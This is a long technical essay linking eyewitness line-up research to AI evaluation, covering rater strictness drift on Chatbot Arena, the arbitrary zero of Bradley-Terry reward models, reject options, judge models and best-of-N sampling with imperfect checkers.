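Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* that researchers misread this evidence, starting with the removal experiment. Suppose a witness scores each face by how well it matches memory, and picks the best match only if it scores at least 5. The culprit scores 8, one filler scores 6 and the rest score below 5. The witness picks the culprit when he is in the lineup, and the filler who scored 6 when the culprit is removed. This witness consistently applies an absolute standard, yet behaves as relative-judgement theory predicts. Gronlund and colleagues report that a computer model of witnesses with only an absolute standard came close to reproducing Wells's figures.

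Witnesses often pick nobody from a line-up, so they must have some threshold for a match rather than simply naming the closest face. *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* (Flowe and Ebbesen, 2007) notes that witnesses who see all the faces together reject the whole line-up about half the time, both in experiments and in studies of police records.

The removal experiment still shows that the ability to pick the right candidate is a poor predictor of noticing when that candidate is missing. It can't show whether witnesses lack an acceptance threshold or set it too low. The difference matters because a judge without a threshold needs a different procedure, while a judge whose threshold is too low needs to raise it and will then reject some right answers too.

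Flowe and Ebbesen repeated the removal experiment with line-ups that showed the faces together and line-ups that showed them one at a time. People who saw the faces one at a time picked fillers less often overall, but their choices shifted from the missing face to a filler at the same rate as those of people who saw the faces together. Clark and Davey had found the same in 2005. If the shift came from comparing faces, showing them one at a time should have reduced it.

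Another possible reading is that people keep comparing faces even when they see them one at a time. Clark and Davey found some evidence for this. When only one filler resembled the culprit, witnesses chose that filler more often if he appeared fourth than if he appeared second. They seem to have held out for a better match early on and become less strict as their chances ran out.

A more direct test is to tell people how to judge. In four experiments, reported in *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*, Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019) told participants either to compare the faces with each other or to judge each one separately. Correct and false identifications were about as common under both instructions. *Improving lineup effectiveness through manipulation of eyewitness judgment strategies*, a thesis from the same university, reports the same result from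 two experiments with 192 and 584 participants. Instructions may not change how people decide, but the thesis also used a ranking task meant to make participants compare the faces, and that made no substantial difference either.

Comparing faces may even help people judge a suspect. In *Why are lineups better than showups*, Colloff and Wixted showed some participants a suspect alone and others the same suspect beside five similar faces that they were not allowed to choose. The second group was better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, probably because seeing similar faces together makes it obvious which features they share and so can't help to identify anyone.

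### Caution and accuracy

The other objection is that sequential showing may only make witnesses more reluctant to choose. Researchers had often compared procedures by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones, and a higher ratio looked like better performance. But the ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious. Gronlund and colleagues illustrate this with a model witness whose memory, and therefore ability to tell the guilty from the innocent, stays the same. With a low threshold for choosing, the witness identifies 63% of guilty suspects and 15% of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.2. With a higher threshold, the figures are 50% and 6%, a ratio of 8.3, and with a still higher one, 37% and 2%, a ratio of 18.5.

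Caution alone doesn't explain the 1985 result. On the simplest version of this model, witnesses who became cautious enough to lower correct identifications from 58% to 50% would also lower false ones from 43% to about 35%, but Lindsay and Wells found 17%. However, 87% of the studies comparing the two kinds of line-up had less extreme results than this first one. A 2011 review put the drop at 22% for false identifications and 8% for correct ones, but it counted choices of fillers as choices of an innocent suspect. Correcting this reduces the 22% to 4%.

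More recent comparisons measure accuracy across a range of thresholds, to avoid mistaking caution for accuracy. According to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (2023), some of them find that witnesses do better when they see all the faces together, and others find no difference. Gronlund and colleagues similarly conclude that warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent makes them more cautious but no more accurate.

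Caution still helps when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. A judge who approves fewer answers will approve fewer wrong ones, and little is lost if nearly every list lacks a right answer. But caution is a poor substitute for being able to tell whether the right answer is present, because it also makes the judge reject right answers.

### Noticing absence or declining to guess

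A witness can correctly reject a line-up without noticing that the culprit is missing. Some witnesses pick nobody because they can tell that none of these people is the culprit, while others do so because no face seems familiar and guessing seems unwise. Winter, Menne and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, developed a way to separate these two cases. In their model, a witness facing a line-up without the culprit first has some chance of detecting his absence. A witness who doesn't detect it may pick a suspect who stands out unfairly, guess among all the faces, or pick nobody. The model estimates each probability from how often witnesses choose the suspect, a filler or nobody in line-ups with and without the culprit.

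In *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024) applied this model to people who had watched a video of four football hooligans attacking a rival fan. When participants saw all the faces together, their estimated chance of detecting the culprit's absence was 0.04 (standard error 0.05), so it may well have been zero. Nearly all the correct rejections came from people who did not guess. Telling participants that the culprit was unlikely to be in the line-up made them guess less.

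In easier conditions, people can notice that the right option is missing. Winter and colleagues estimated that participants noticed the culprit's absence more often when they could readily rule out every face in the line-up. The wrong answers to 17 × 24 are just as easy to rule out, because they aren't divisible by 3. Resemblance offers no such test, since an innocent person can look somewhat like the culprit.

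The figure of 0.04 depends on the model's assumption that detection is all or nothing. McAdoo and Gronlund tested whether memory for faces works like that by having people rank faces from most to least likely to be one they had studied. When people failed to put the right face first, they were more likely to put it second if they had studied it well. Guesses would not have depended on how well they had studied the face, so some memory of it must have remained. If memory is graded, rejecting a line-up may only mean that no face seemed familiar enough, and there may be no separate experience of noticing that someone is missing.

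Sensing that the right face is present may also be partly separate from knowing which one it is. *Using visual imagery to manipulate recognition memory for faces* (2025) describes an experiment in which visual imagery seems to have improved people's sense that the right face was present without improving their ability to pick it out. The paper offers this only as a possible interpretation, but it fits the view that ranking options and accepting one are different abilities.

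### Raters who can reject both answers

People who rate AI answers seldom have a known correct answer to look for. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, write their own questions. The public record of their votes omits the questions and answers, so researchers can't use it to check how often the answers visitors called bad were wrong, only whether people who are free to reject every answer keep to the same standard.

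To find out, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that had stayed the same, meaning dated versions that companies had published as fixed and open models whose weights nobody had altered. Pairs of these models received 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Most pairs were compared for only a few months, so this trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

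From January to August 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, but voters' preferences between the models held steady. Among voters who chose a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Its share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes and few models. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed about as common as before.

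The threshold model explains how this can happen. Suppose the two answers have qualities 6 and 4. If the voter's acceptance threshold *r* is 5, the first answer wins. If *r* rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better by the same amount. A higher threshold could still change how the models rank, because it changes which comparisons end with a winner, and those that drop out might have favoured one model more than the rest did. This seems not to have mattered in 2024.

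Voters may reject more answers because their threshold *r* has risen, or because they read more closely and find more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier, and votes alone are not enough to tell them apart. The answers could also have got worse for reasons unrelated to the voters' standards, such as people asking harder questions.

### Harder questions or stricter voters?

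The record includes each question's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for difficulty. Adjusting for these reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy questions in English with a single exchange, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. It appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

A company can change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for example by limiting the length of its answers. Among models whose answers stayed stable in length, the share rose by 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website don't explain the rise either, since the share also rose between those changes.

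These checks make harder questions an unlikely explanation but can't exclude it, because two questions with the same labels may still differ a good deal. The best test would repeat identical questions. The closest available data are votes on questions recorded as recurring often. They show a similar rise of 1.61 points, but the standard error is 0.96, so the true figure is very uncertain.

A change in who was voting could have produced the trend without anyone becoming stricter. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who had taken part for at least a month, and found that the same voter's rate rose by 1.90 points a month on average. The rise was 2.30 points when they compared votes by the same voter on the same pair of models, cast more than a month apart. The record identifies voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.

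People who joined later were also stricter. For the same pair of models, the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. They can't have learned this from earlier votes on the site, unless they had used it from another address. Many had probably used better AI systems elsewhere, although the data don't record this. But voters were no harsher just after a comparison that included a strong model.

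The results suggest that people's expectations rose gradually as AI improved. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Because the models' average quality rose almost steadily over time, the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same period.

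### Correcting for a moving standard

A reject button lets an overseer learn whether judges find any of the options acceptable, which a forced choice doesn't show, but judges' standards can change over time. Someone who tracked one unchanged model by its "both are bad" votes would have concluded that it was getting worse. If developers pool these votes from different years to decide which answers are good enough for training, they mix lenient standards with strict ones. Annotators' standards for labeling a pair as having no valid answer could drift in the same way.

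Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using unchanged models as a reference. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's comparisons rises from 15% to 21% between January and May. If the share rises by 5 points over the same months on comparisons between other unchanged models, only the remaining 1 point might reflect the model itself. They tested this correction on the eighteen unchanged models with the most data. Before the correction, the share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and seventeen of the models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and three models still appeared to be getting significantly worse.

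The correction subtracts the trend in the other comparisons, so it removes a shared change whatever the cause. It would also have worked if questions had become harder for every model. The correction is therefore useful to anyone tracking a model, but its success is not further evidence that the voters had changed. For a stricter reference, raters would judge the same questions and saved answers again at intervals, so that neither the questions nor the answers could differ.

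Chen and colleagues also recommend asking raters for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable. The forced choice would preserve the ranking even when a rater rejects every answer. They would report acceptability with and without the correction, because a rise in standards may be justified. If people rely on AI for more demanding work than they did in 2023, an answer that was good enough then may be inadequate now.

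Unchanged references can show that raters have become stricter, but not whether their original standard was right. To test that standard, an overseer needs some answers of known quality, including lists where every answer is wrong, like Wells's blank line-ups. The share of those lists that raters reject would measure how well they notice a missing answer, and the share of good answers they reject would show how much of their apparent skill was only caution.

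## Can comparisons show that every answer is bad?

Raters with a reject button can report that neither answer is acceptable. Most preference data come from raters who had no such button, and developers train reward models on the resulting comparisons. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a low top score doesn't show that every answer is bad. To learn how high an acceptable answer must score, a developer needs another kind of label, or has to let raters compare each answer with the option of choosing nothing.

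### From choices to scores

The standard method for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, build it up from a rater whose perception is slightly random. Each answer has a score *r*, and the rater perceives its quality as *r* + ε, where ε is random noise. The rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 when

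*r*₁ + ε₁ > *r*₂ + ε₂, or equivalently ε₂ − ε₁ < *r*₁ − *r*₂

The model assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a simple S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, rising to 88% with a 2-point lead and 95% with a 3-point lead.

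Developers train a reward model by adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen beats rejected). Suppose a rater preferred 398 to 428 as the product of 17 and 24. The penalty is 0.31 whether the model scores them 2 and 1 or −2 and −3.

### The missing zero

Adding a constant *c* to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the difference between any two scores unchanged, because (*r*₁ + *c*) − (*r*₂ + *c*) = *r*₁ − *r*₂. Every predicted preference therefore stays the same, and so does the penalty. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

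Even a million votes on the answers to one question would not determine their common level, though they would measure the gaps between the answers very precisely. Full rankings have the same limitation. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings and gives each item a positive strength. Multiplying every strength by the same factor is equivalent to adding a constant to every score, and it changes no prediction. Fang and colleagues prove that the level is also undetermined when the noise is not Gumbel but follows a normal distribution whose spread varies between answers. In that case, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores either.

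Raters might choose more randomly between two terrible answers than between two good ones, which would be a clue that both are bad. But a Bradley-Terry model would give the two terrible answers similar scores, just as it would for two excellent answers with the same near-even split.

A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers. The same network scores the answers to every prompt, so the overall level of its scores on any one prompt depends on its starting weights and what it has learned about answers in general. That level may partly follow quality, since a network that has learned to score gibberish below sense on one prompt may also give gibberish a low score on another. But nothing in the training checks whether the level follows quality.

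A reward model can be called "calibrated" even if its scores don't show whether every answer is bad. Thies and colleagues call a model calibrated if the preferences it predicts with 73% confidence come true 73% of the time. They found that reward models with better calibration mostly did better on a standard benchmark. But a model could pass this test perfectly with scores of 2 and 1 or of −2 and −3, because only the difference between the scores matters. Thies and colleagues also mention an older use of the word, for rankings with a pivot point that separates relevant items from irrelevant ones, and comparisons lack such a pivot.

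*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer wherever a system uses reward scores to decide whether an answer is safe to release. Developers would have to fit this layer to answers that someone has judged good or bad in absolute terms. Even then, one cut-off may not suit every prompt. If acceptable answers start at a score of 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, a cut-off of 1 accepts some bad answers to the first and rejects some good answers to the second.

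### Letting the rater choose nothing

Economists who model what people buy usually include the possibility of buying nothing, which they call the outside option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to reward models. The rater sees one or more answers and can pick one or reject them all. Rejection has a score, *C*, which represents how good an answer to this prompt has to be. The model adds separate Gumbel noise to each score, including *C*, and the rater chooses the option with the highest total.

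With Gumbel noise, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(score), however many options there are. Only differences matter here too, so Rho and Lee subtract *C* from everything. Each answer then has a score *R* = *r* − *C*, and rejection has a score of zero. Since exp(0) = 1, the probabilities are

P(choose answer *i*) = exp(*Rᵢ*) / (1 + exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂) + …)

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂) + …)

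Two pairs of answers, one scoring 2 and 1 and the other −2 and −3, show the difference this makes.

| Scores | Choose first (%) | Choose second (%) | Reject both (%) | First answer's share in a forced choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 73.1 |
| −2 and −3 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 84.4 | 73.1 |

In a forced choice, the two pairs produce identical data. Once raters can reject both answers, they reject the better pair 9% of the time and the worse pair 84% of the time. The level of the scores now affects what raters do, so it can be determined from the data. Dividing one formula by the other gives P(choose answer *i*) / P(reject all) = exp(*Rᵢ*), so an answer's score is the logarithm of that ratio. In the lower row, raters choose the first answer 11.4% of the time and reject both 84.4% of the time, so the first answer's score is the logarithm of 11.4/84.4, which is −2.

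The model is a noisy version of the threshold rule that Chen and colleagues applied to Chatbot Arena. It preserves the ranking because subtracting *C* from every answer leaves the differences between answers unchanged.

Rho and Lee call an answer acceptable if its *R* is positive, meaning that raters would keep it more often than not if it were the only one on offer. This label reflects the raters' judgment, so it is no more reliable than they are. If most of them can't multiply and 418 looks plausible, 418 will get a positive score.

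### What the outside option assumes

The formulas give each answer independent noise, so every extra answer adds another chance that one will beat rejection. If raters see a single answer with a score of −2, the formula predicts that they will reject it 88% of the time. If they see eight copies of that answer, the predicted rejection rate falls to 48%, although someone who rejected the answer once would surely reject eight copies of it. Rho and Lee accept the independence assumption as a tolerable approximation and note that tasks with closely related answers would need a better model of the noise. Answers that one language model generates for the same prompt are often closely related, so the approximation could be poor for long lists.

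They also let the standard *C* vary with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't in a factual answer. But they never estimate *C* separately, and the data show only the difference between quality and standard. If raters become stricter over time, as the Arena's voters seem to have done, every *R* falls exactly as it would if the answers got worse.

Rho and Lee tested the idea with simulated raters. A small language model wrote two continuations of a film review, and a program scored the sentiment of each from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), with zero as the standard. Rho and Lee added Gumbel noise to both scores and to the zero, recorded the highest of the three as the rater's choice, and trained the reward model on 10,000 such records. Because the choices were generated with the same formulas that the reward model assumes, the test can't show whether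 human rejections follow those formulas.

The simulated raters were also very erratic because the noise was large compared with the range of scores. Even when both continuations had the lowest possible score of −1, the raters would reject the pair only 58% of the time. A reward model can still learn from enough of this data, but a careful human annotator would presumably give much clearer labels. Rho and Lee then used the model to decide when to stop sampling answers.

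### Rejections that developers discard or rebalance

Machine-learning teams often rebalance their data when one label is rarer than the others. Doing this with rejections moves the zero. Rho and Lee give a formula for the error, in which *Q* is an option's true share of choices and *H* is its share after rebalancing:

error in *R* = log(*H*(answer) / *Q*(answer)) − log(*H*(reject) / *Q*(reject))

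Suppose raters choose each of two answers 40% of the time and reject both 20% of the time, and a developer resamples the data until each outcome makes up a third. The resulting error is log(0.83) − log(1.67), or about −0.69. Every score drops by that amount, so an answer with a true score of 0.5 ends up at −0.19 and looks unacceptable. The mistake is hard to spot because the ranking stays the same. A developer who recorded the original shares could subtract the error.

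Rho and Lee suggest using the share of lists that raters reject as information about the model that wrote the answers. If raters reject most of them, the remedy is to improve that model. If they reject almost none, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough.

Deleting all the rejections is the extreme case. *H*(reject) becomes zero, the error grows without limit, and no zero point remains. The "Neither response is valid" labels that NVIDIA's annotators could give were all deleted in this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier NVIDIA dataset where the label first appeared. Annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. A separate code, −100, was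 for pairs so bad that looking for a winner was pointless.

The team then excluded the −100 ratings. Under 10% of the samples had fewer than three usable annotations, because annotators had either skipped them or marked both answers invalid. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed the affected samples. Bradley-Terry training requires each comparison to have a winner, so removing them made sense for a team that wanted a model to rank answers. Rho and Lee point out that the label already functioned as an outside option, though it wasn't called one, and that NVIDIA used it only to clean the data.

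### Other ways to fix the zero

HelpSteer2 contains another source of absolute judgements. Before comparing the two answers, annotators rated each one from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. If a reward model learns to predict these ratings, its scores have some meaning on their own, since a predicted helpfulness of 1 is low regardless of the other answer. Somebody still has to decide which rating is good enough, but the same scale applies to every prompt.

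Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Llama 3.1 70B on the same prompts and answers. On the benchmark RewardBench, the model that predicted helpfulness ratings picked the better answer 93.0% of the time, while those trained from scratch on comparisons scored between 91.5% and 92.7%. Learning an absolute scale therefore didn't harm the ranking. But comparisons do pick up finer differences. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating.

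The team trained its best model, which reached 94.1%, on ratings first and then on comparisons. Training on comparisons improved the ranking, but the Bradley-Terry penalty does not keep the scores on the rating scale, so they may have drifted from it.

Fang and colleagues propose a cheaper kind of absolute label, which rates each answer as bad, normal or good. The boundaries between these classes are two fixed points on the scale, and the shares of judgements that put an answer above each one determine both its score and how much opinions of it vary. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 2, and 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower one and 16% above the upper one. If the noise is normally distributed, the answer's score is 1, midway between the boundaries, and the standard deviation is 1.

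The method can place answers on an absolute scale only as accurately as its labels do. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models or from scores given by human or model judges. They centred these scores on the training set's average and drew the two boundaries at fixed percentiles, so "bad" meant among the lowest-scoring answers in the data. If every answer in a dataset were wrong, this procedure would still label some of them good. The method improves the ranking, which was the aim, but developers who want to detect when every answer is bad would need somebody to judge each answer against a standard that doesn't depend on the other answers.

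Developers can also include the rejection as one of the answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared candidate responses to 100 legal questions, each with six variants of the retrieved documents. When the documents didn't contain the answer, a response that abstained beat any response that attempted an answer. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties.

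An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can learn from comparisons that include abstentions, because it scores an abstention like any other response. An abstention that outscores every attempted answer to a prompt is in effect a rejection of them all, so comparisons can show that every answer is bad if declining to answer is one of the options compared.

However, the rule for the legal data favoured abstention only when the documents didn't contain the answer. When they did, any attempt beat an abstention, and correctness mattered only between two attempts. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to recognise documents that can't support an answer, but not to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer when the documents contain the right one. Applied to 17 × 24, which has a correct answer, the rule would rank 418 above "I don't know".

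### Ties and pairs that nobody can compare

A tie button is a poor substitute for a reject button, because a tie depends on the gap between the answers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a standard extension of Bradley-Terry, which Rao and Kupper introduced in 1967. The rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some margin. If the margin is 0.5, answers scoring 2 and 1 tie 20% of the time, and so do answers scoring −2 and −3, because adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the gap.

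Many analyses don't keep ties as a separate outcome. Arena rankings commonly count a tie as half a win for each model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) drops ties from its main analysis and tries half-votes as an alternative. Among pairs of Arena models that many people had compared, it found more ties where the models were closely matched, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of preference. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that closeness in rating barely predicted whether an individual vote would be a tie. Both findings can be right, because averaging hundreds of votes per pair can reveal a tendency that is weak in any single vote. Tang and colleagues also found ties 37% more likely on very easy questions, where both answers are probably fine.

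Some judging protocols explicitly use the same verdict for ties between good answers and ties between bad ones. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets a model judge declare "no preference", since both solutions might be equally correct or equally incorrect. This avoids adding an arbitrary winner to the tournament, but the judge has no way to record that both solutions are wrong.

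Annotation guidelines can separate the two cases by adding a label. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reserves "Tie" for two answers of comparably high quality and adds "Both Fail" for two answers with serious faults, such as invented quotations or references. A rater who marks 398 and 428 "Both Fail" doesn't record that 398 is closer to the correct answer, so a developer who also wants the ranking has to ask for it separately.

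Raters may also decline to choose because they can't compare the answers. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of choice that permits this. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chances of choosing each of the two options must add up to 100%. In this theory the sum can be lower, and the remainder is the chance of abstaining. One of the paper's examples is a poll on two possible conference keynote speakers whose profiles seem too different to compare, so a voter might abstain even if both are excellent.

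Under the outside-option model the two chances also add up to less than 100%, so "declined to choose" could mean either that the rater couldn't compare the answers or that neither was good enough. Offering the rater two copies of the same answer would distinguish these cases. Zhou and colleagues assume that nobody abstains when the copies are identical, since anything is comparable with itself. But with two copies of an answer that scores −2, the outside-option model predicts that raters reject both 79% of the time. The assumption therefore rules out abstaining because the answers aren't good enough. If raters can skip without giving a reason, a developer can't separate the two kinds of abstention, and treating every skip as a rejection would penalise good answers that happen to be very different from each other.

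### Models that grade in pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested single-answer grading and pairwise comparison with GPT-5 as the judge. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with several answers from Llama models and a reference score for every answer. When GPT-5 graded answers individually from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and gave two similar answers the same score about two-thirds of the time.

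Landesberg then gave the judge 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better, with a tie allowed. On 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's individual scores had tied although the reference scores favoured one answer. When asked to compare the answers in those pairs, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of them, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. Accuracy was higher when the reference scores were far apart (94%) than when they were close (66%). Comparing two answers directly achieved 61% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, while individual scores achieved 21%. The advantage was less consistent when the judge had to pick from four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

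So the judge could perceive differences that did not show up in its scores. The experiment does not test whether the judge could tell that neither answer was acceptable. The judge had no way to reject both, and the reference scores have no agreed passing mark. Each prompt came with only one deliberately bad answer, so the pairs included a bad answer with a normal one but never two deliberately bad ones.

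The judge, GPT-5, also seems to have named winners where the reference scores were tied. GPT-5's individual scores and the reference scores both tied on about 520 pairs, according to the published rates. GPT-5 declared only about 270 ties across all 7,000 pairs, and nearly 80 of those were on pairs where the reference had a preference. Even if all the remaining ties were among the 520 pairs, GPT-5 named a winner in more than 60% of those pairs. Some of these choices may reflect real differences that the reference scores don't capture.

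Landesberg writes that a judge scoring answers individually can abstain by giving them tied scores. This has one advantage over a tie vote, because a developer can still see the scores. If two answers both get 20, the developer can see that the judge thought much less of them than of two answers that both get 90. A direct comparison doesn't show this difference because it gives only a winner.

Individual scores appear to be better at judging a whole list than at choosing from it. The judge's scores correlate with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers to all prompts, but at only 0.27 once differences between prompts are removed. Combined with the published variances, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the judge's average score for a prompt and the reference average. Landesberg treats this agreement about prompts as a distraction because it makes a judge look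 better at selecting answers than it is. The same agreement is useful for telling whether all the answers to a prompt are poor, though how useful is unclear, because it may partly reflect the type of question rather than the quality of the answers.

A sensible approach would be to compare the answers directly to pick a winner, then use an individual score to decide whether to accept it. The individual score would need to be tested separately on answers known to be bad.

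### Tests that always include a right answer

The usual tests of reward models can't reveal that the scores lack a fixed zero. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In five of its six parts, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the correct one the highest score. Raising or lowering all four scores by 100 wouldn't change the result. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall, which measures only how well it ranks answers.

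The remaining part, called "Ties", has 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the right answers. This is closer to a test of acceptance because it requires a clear boundary between good and bad answers. But the boundary can fall at a different score for each question, and every question still has a right answer on the list.

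Malik and colleagues tried two ways of using language models as judges, asking them either to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each one separately, and reported whichever worked better. The ratings could have shown whether a judge finds any answer acceptable, but the benchmark uses them only to find the highest-rated answer.

Other researchers build the same assumption into prompts and training data. The standard prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tells a model to select the output with the correct answer and forbids it to reply that neither is good. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains a model to choose among 2 to 16 solutions to a problem and requires at least one correct solution in every list. This filter makes sense for teaching selection, because a list of wrong solutions has no correct choice to reward. But a model trained only on such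 lists gets no training in recognizing when every solution is wrong.

There appear to be no published tests that give reward models trained on human comparisons only candidates known to be bad. The closest is *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), which tests a model called Jev that scores the answers on a list. On arithmetic questions, Jev picked the right answer 99% of the time when it was present but rejected only 7% of the lists that lacked it. After the researchers changed the decision threshold to a value they had chosen on separate questions, Jev rejected 79% of the lists without a right answer and still picked the right one 97% of the time when it was present.

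Jev's scores therefore distinguished most of the bad lists from the good ones, but the threshold didn't make use of that information. This is similar to the argument that witnesses who pick an innocent person have a standard but set it too low. Moving the threshold also raised the number of correct rejections on questions about time from 49 to 72 out of 80, with no loss when the answer was present.

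The right threshold depended heavily on the format. It was 0.03 when Jev judged a whole arithmetic list at once and 0.74 when it marked each candidate true or false, so developers would have to reset it for each use, with the help of lists known to contain no right answer. The repair may also not work on an ordinary reward model. A single threshold can correct scores that are all too high by the same amount, but Bradley-Terry training allows the overall level of scores to differ from prompt to prompt.

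Researchers could use existing data to test whether a reward model's scores show that every answer is bad. They could delete the correct answer from each ordinary RewardBench 2 question, much as experimenters did with multiple-choice tests, leaving three answers that the benchmark counts as wrong. If the model's top score after the deletion is usually lower than its top score on other, intact questions, the score carries some information about whether an answer is acceptable. The pairs that NVIDIA's annotators marked as having no valid answer would make a more natural test, because nobody removed a correct answer to create them.

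## Does sampling more answers help when none is right?

If every answer on a list is wrong, the obvious remedy is to generate more. Best-of-*N* sampling generates a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Resampling continues until an answer satisfies a checker, which is a judge that passes or fails each answer separately. A checker can be a language model, a reward model with a minimum score, or a set of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

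More attempts help if the model can sometimes solve the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on 128 competition problems. It solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts the figure rose to 98%, but picking the most common answer still gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

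### How false acceptances add up

Suppose every attempt is wrong and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of *N* answers is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*N*

If a judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% for one answer, 34% for eight, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. The same calculation applies to best-of-*N* with a minimum score, because the top-scoring answer clears the minimum whenever any answer does.

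A real checker's errors on different samples aren't independent. For example, a test that accepts any answer to 17 × 24 divisible by 3 will reject the wrong answers 398, 418 and 428 however often the model repeats them, but it will accept 411, which is also wrong, the first time it appears. A model that keeps making the same few mistakes therefore gives the checker fewer new chances to err than one that makes many different mistakes.

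For the same reason, asking more judges may not help. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, each with verdicts from eight language models. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. A single call to a randomly chosen model accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time, and a majority vote of nine such calls did so 53% of the time. On GPQA's science questions, however, a majority vote of nine calls accepted wrong answers a quarter less often than a single call did.

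### The share of accepted answers that are right

On most hard questions a right answer is rare but possible. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, *t* the chance that the checker passes a right answer, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the model is right once in a hundred attempts and the checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are right and all of them pass. Of the 990 wrong ones, about 50 pass. Only 10 of the 60 accepted answers, or 17%, are right.

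Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer is this share multiplied by the chance that the checker has accepted anything at all. For the same checker and 32 attempts, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that one attempt is right (%) | Accepted answers that are right (%) | Returns a right answer (%) | Returns a wrong answer (%) | Returns nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
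| 5 | 51 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| 1 | 17 | 14 | 72 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 19 |

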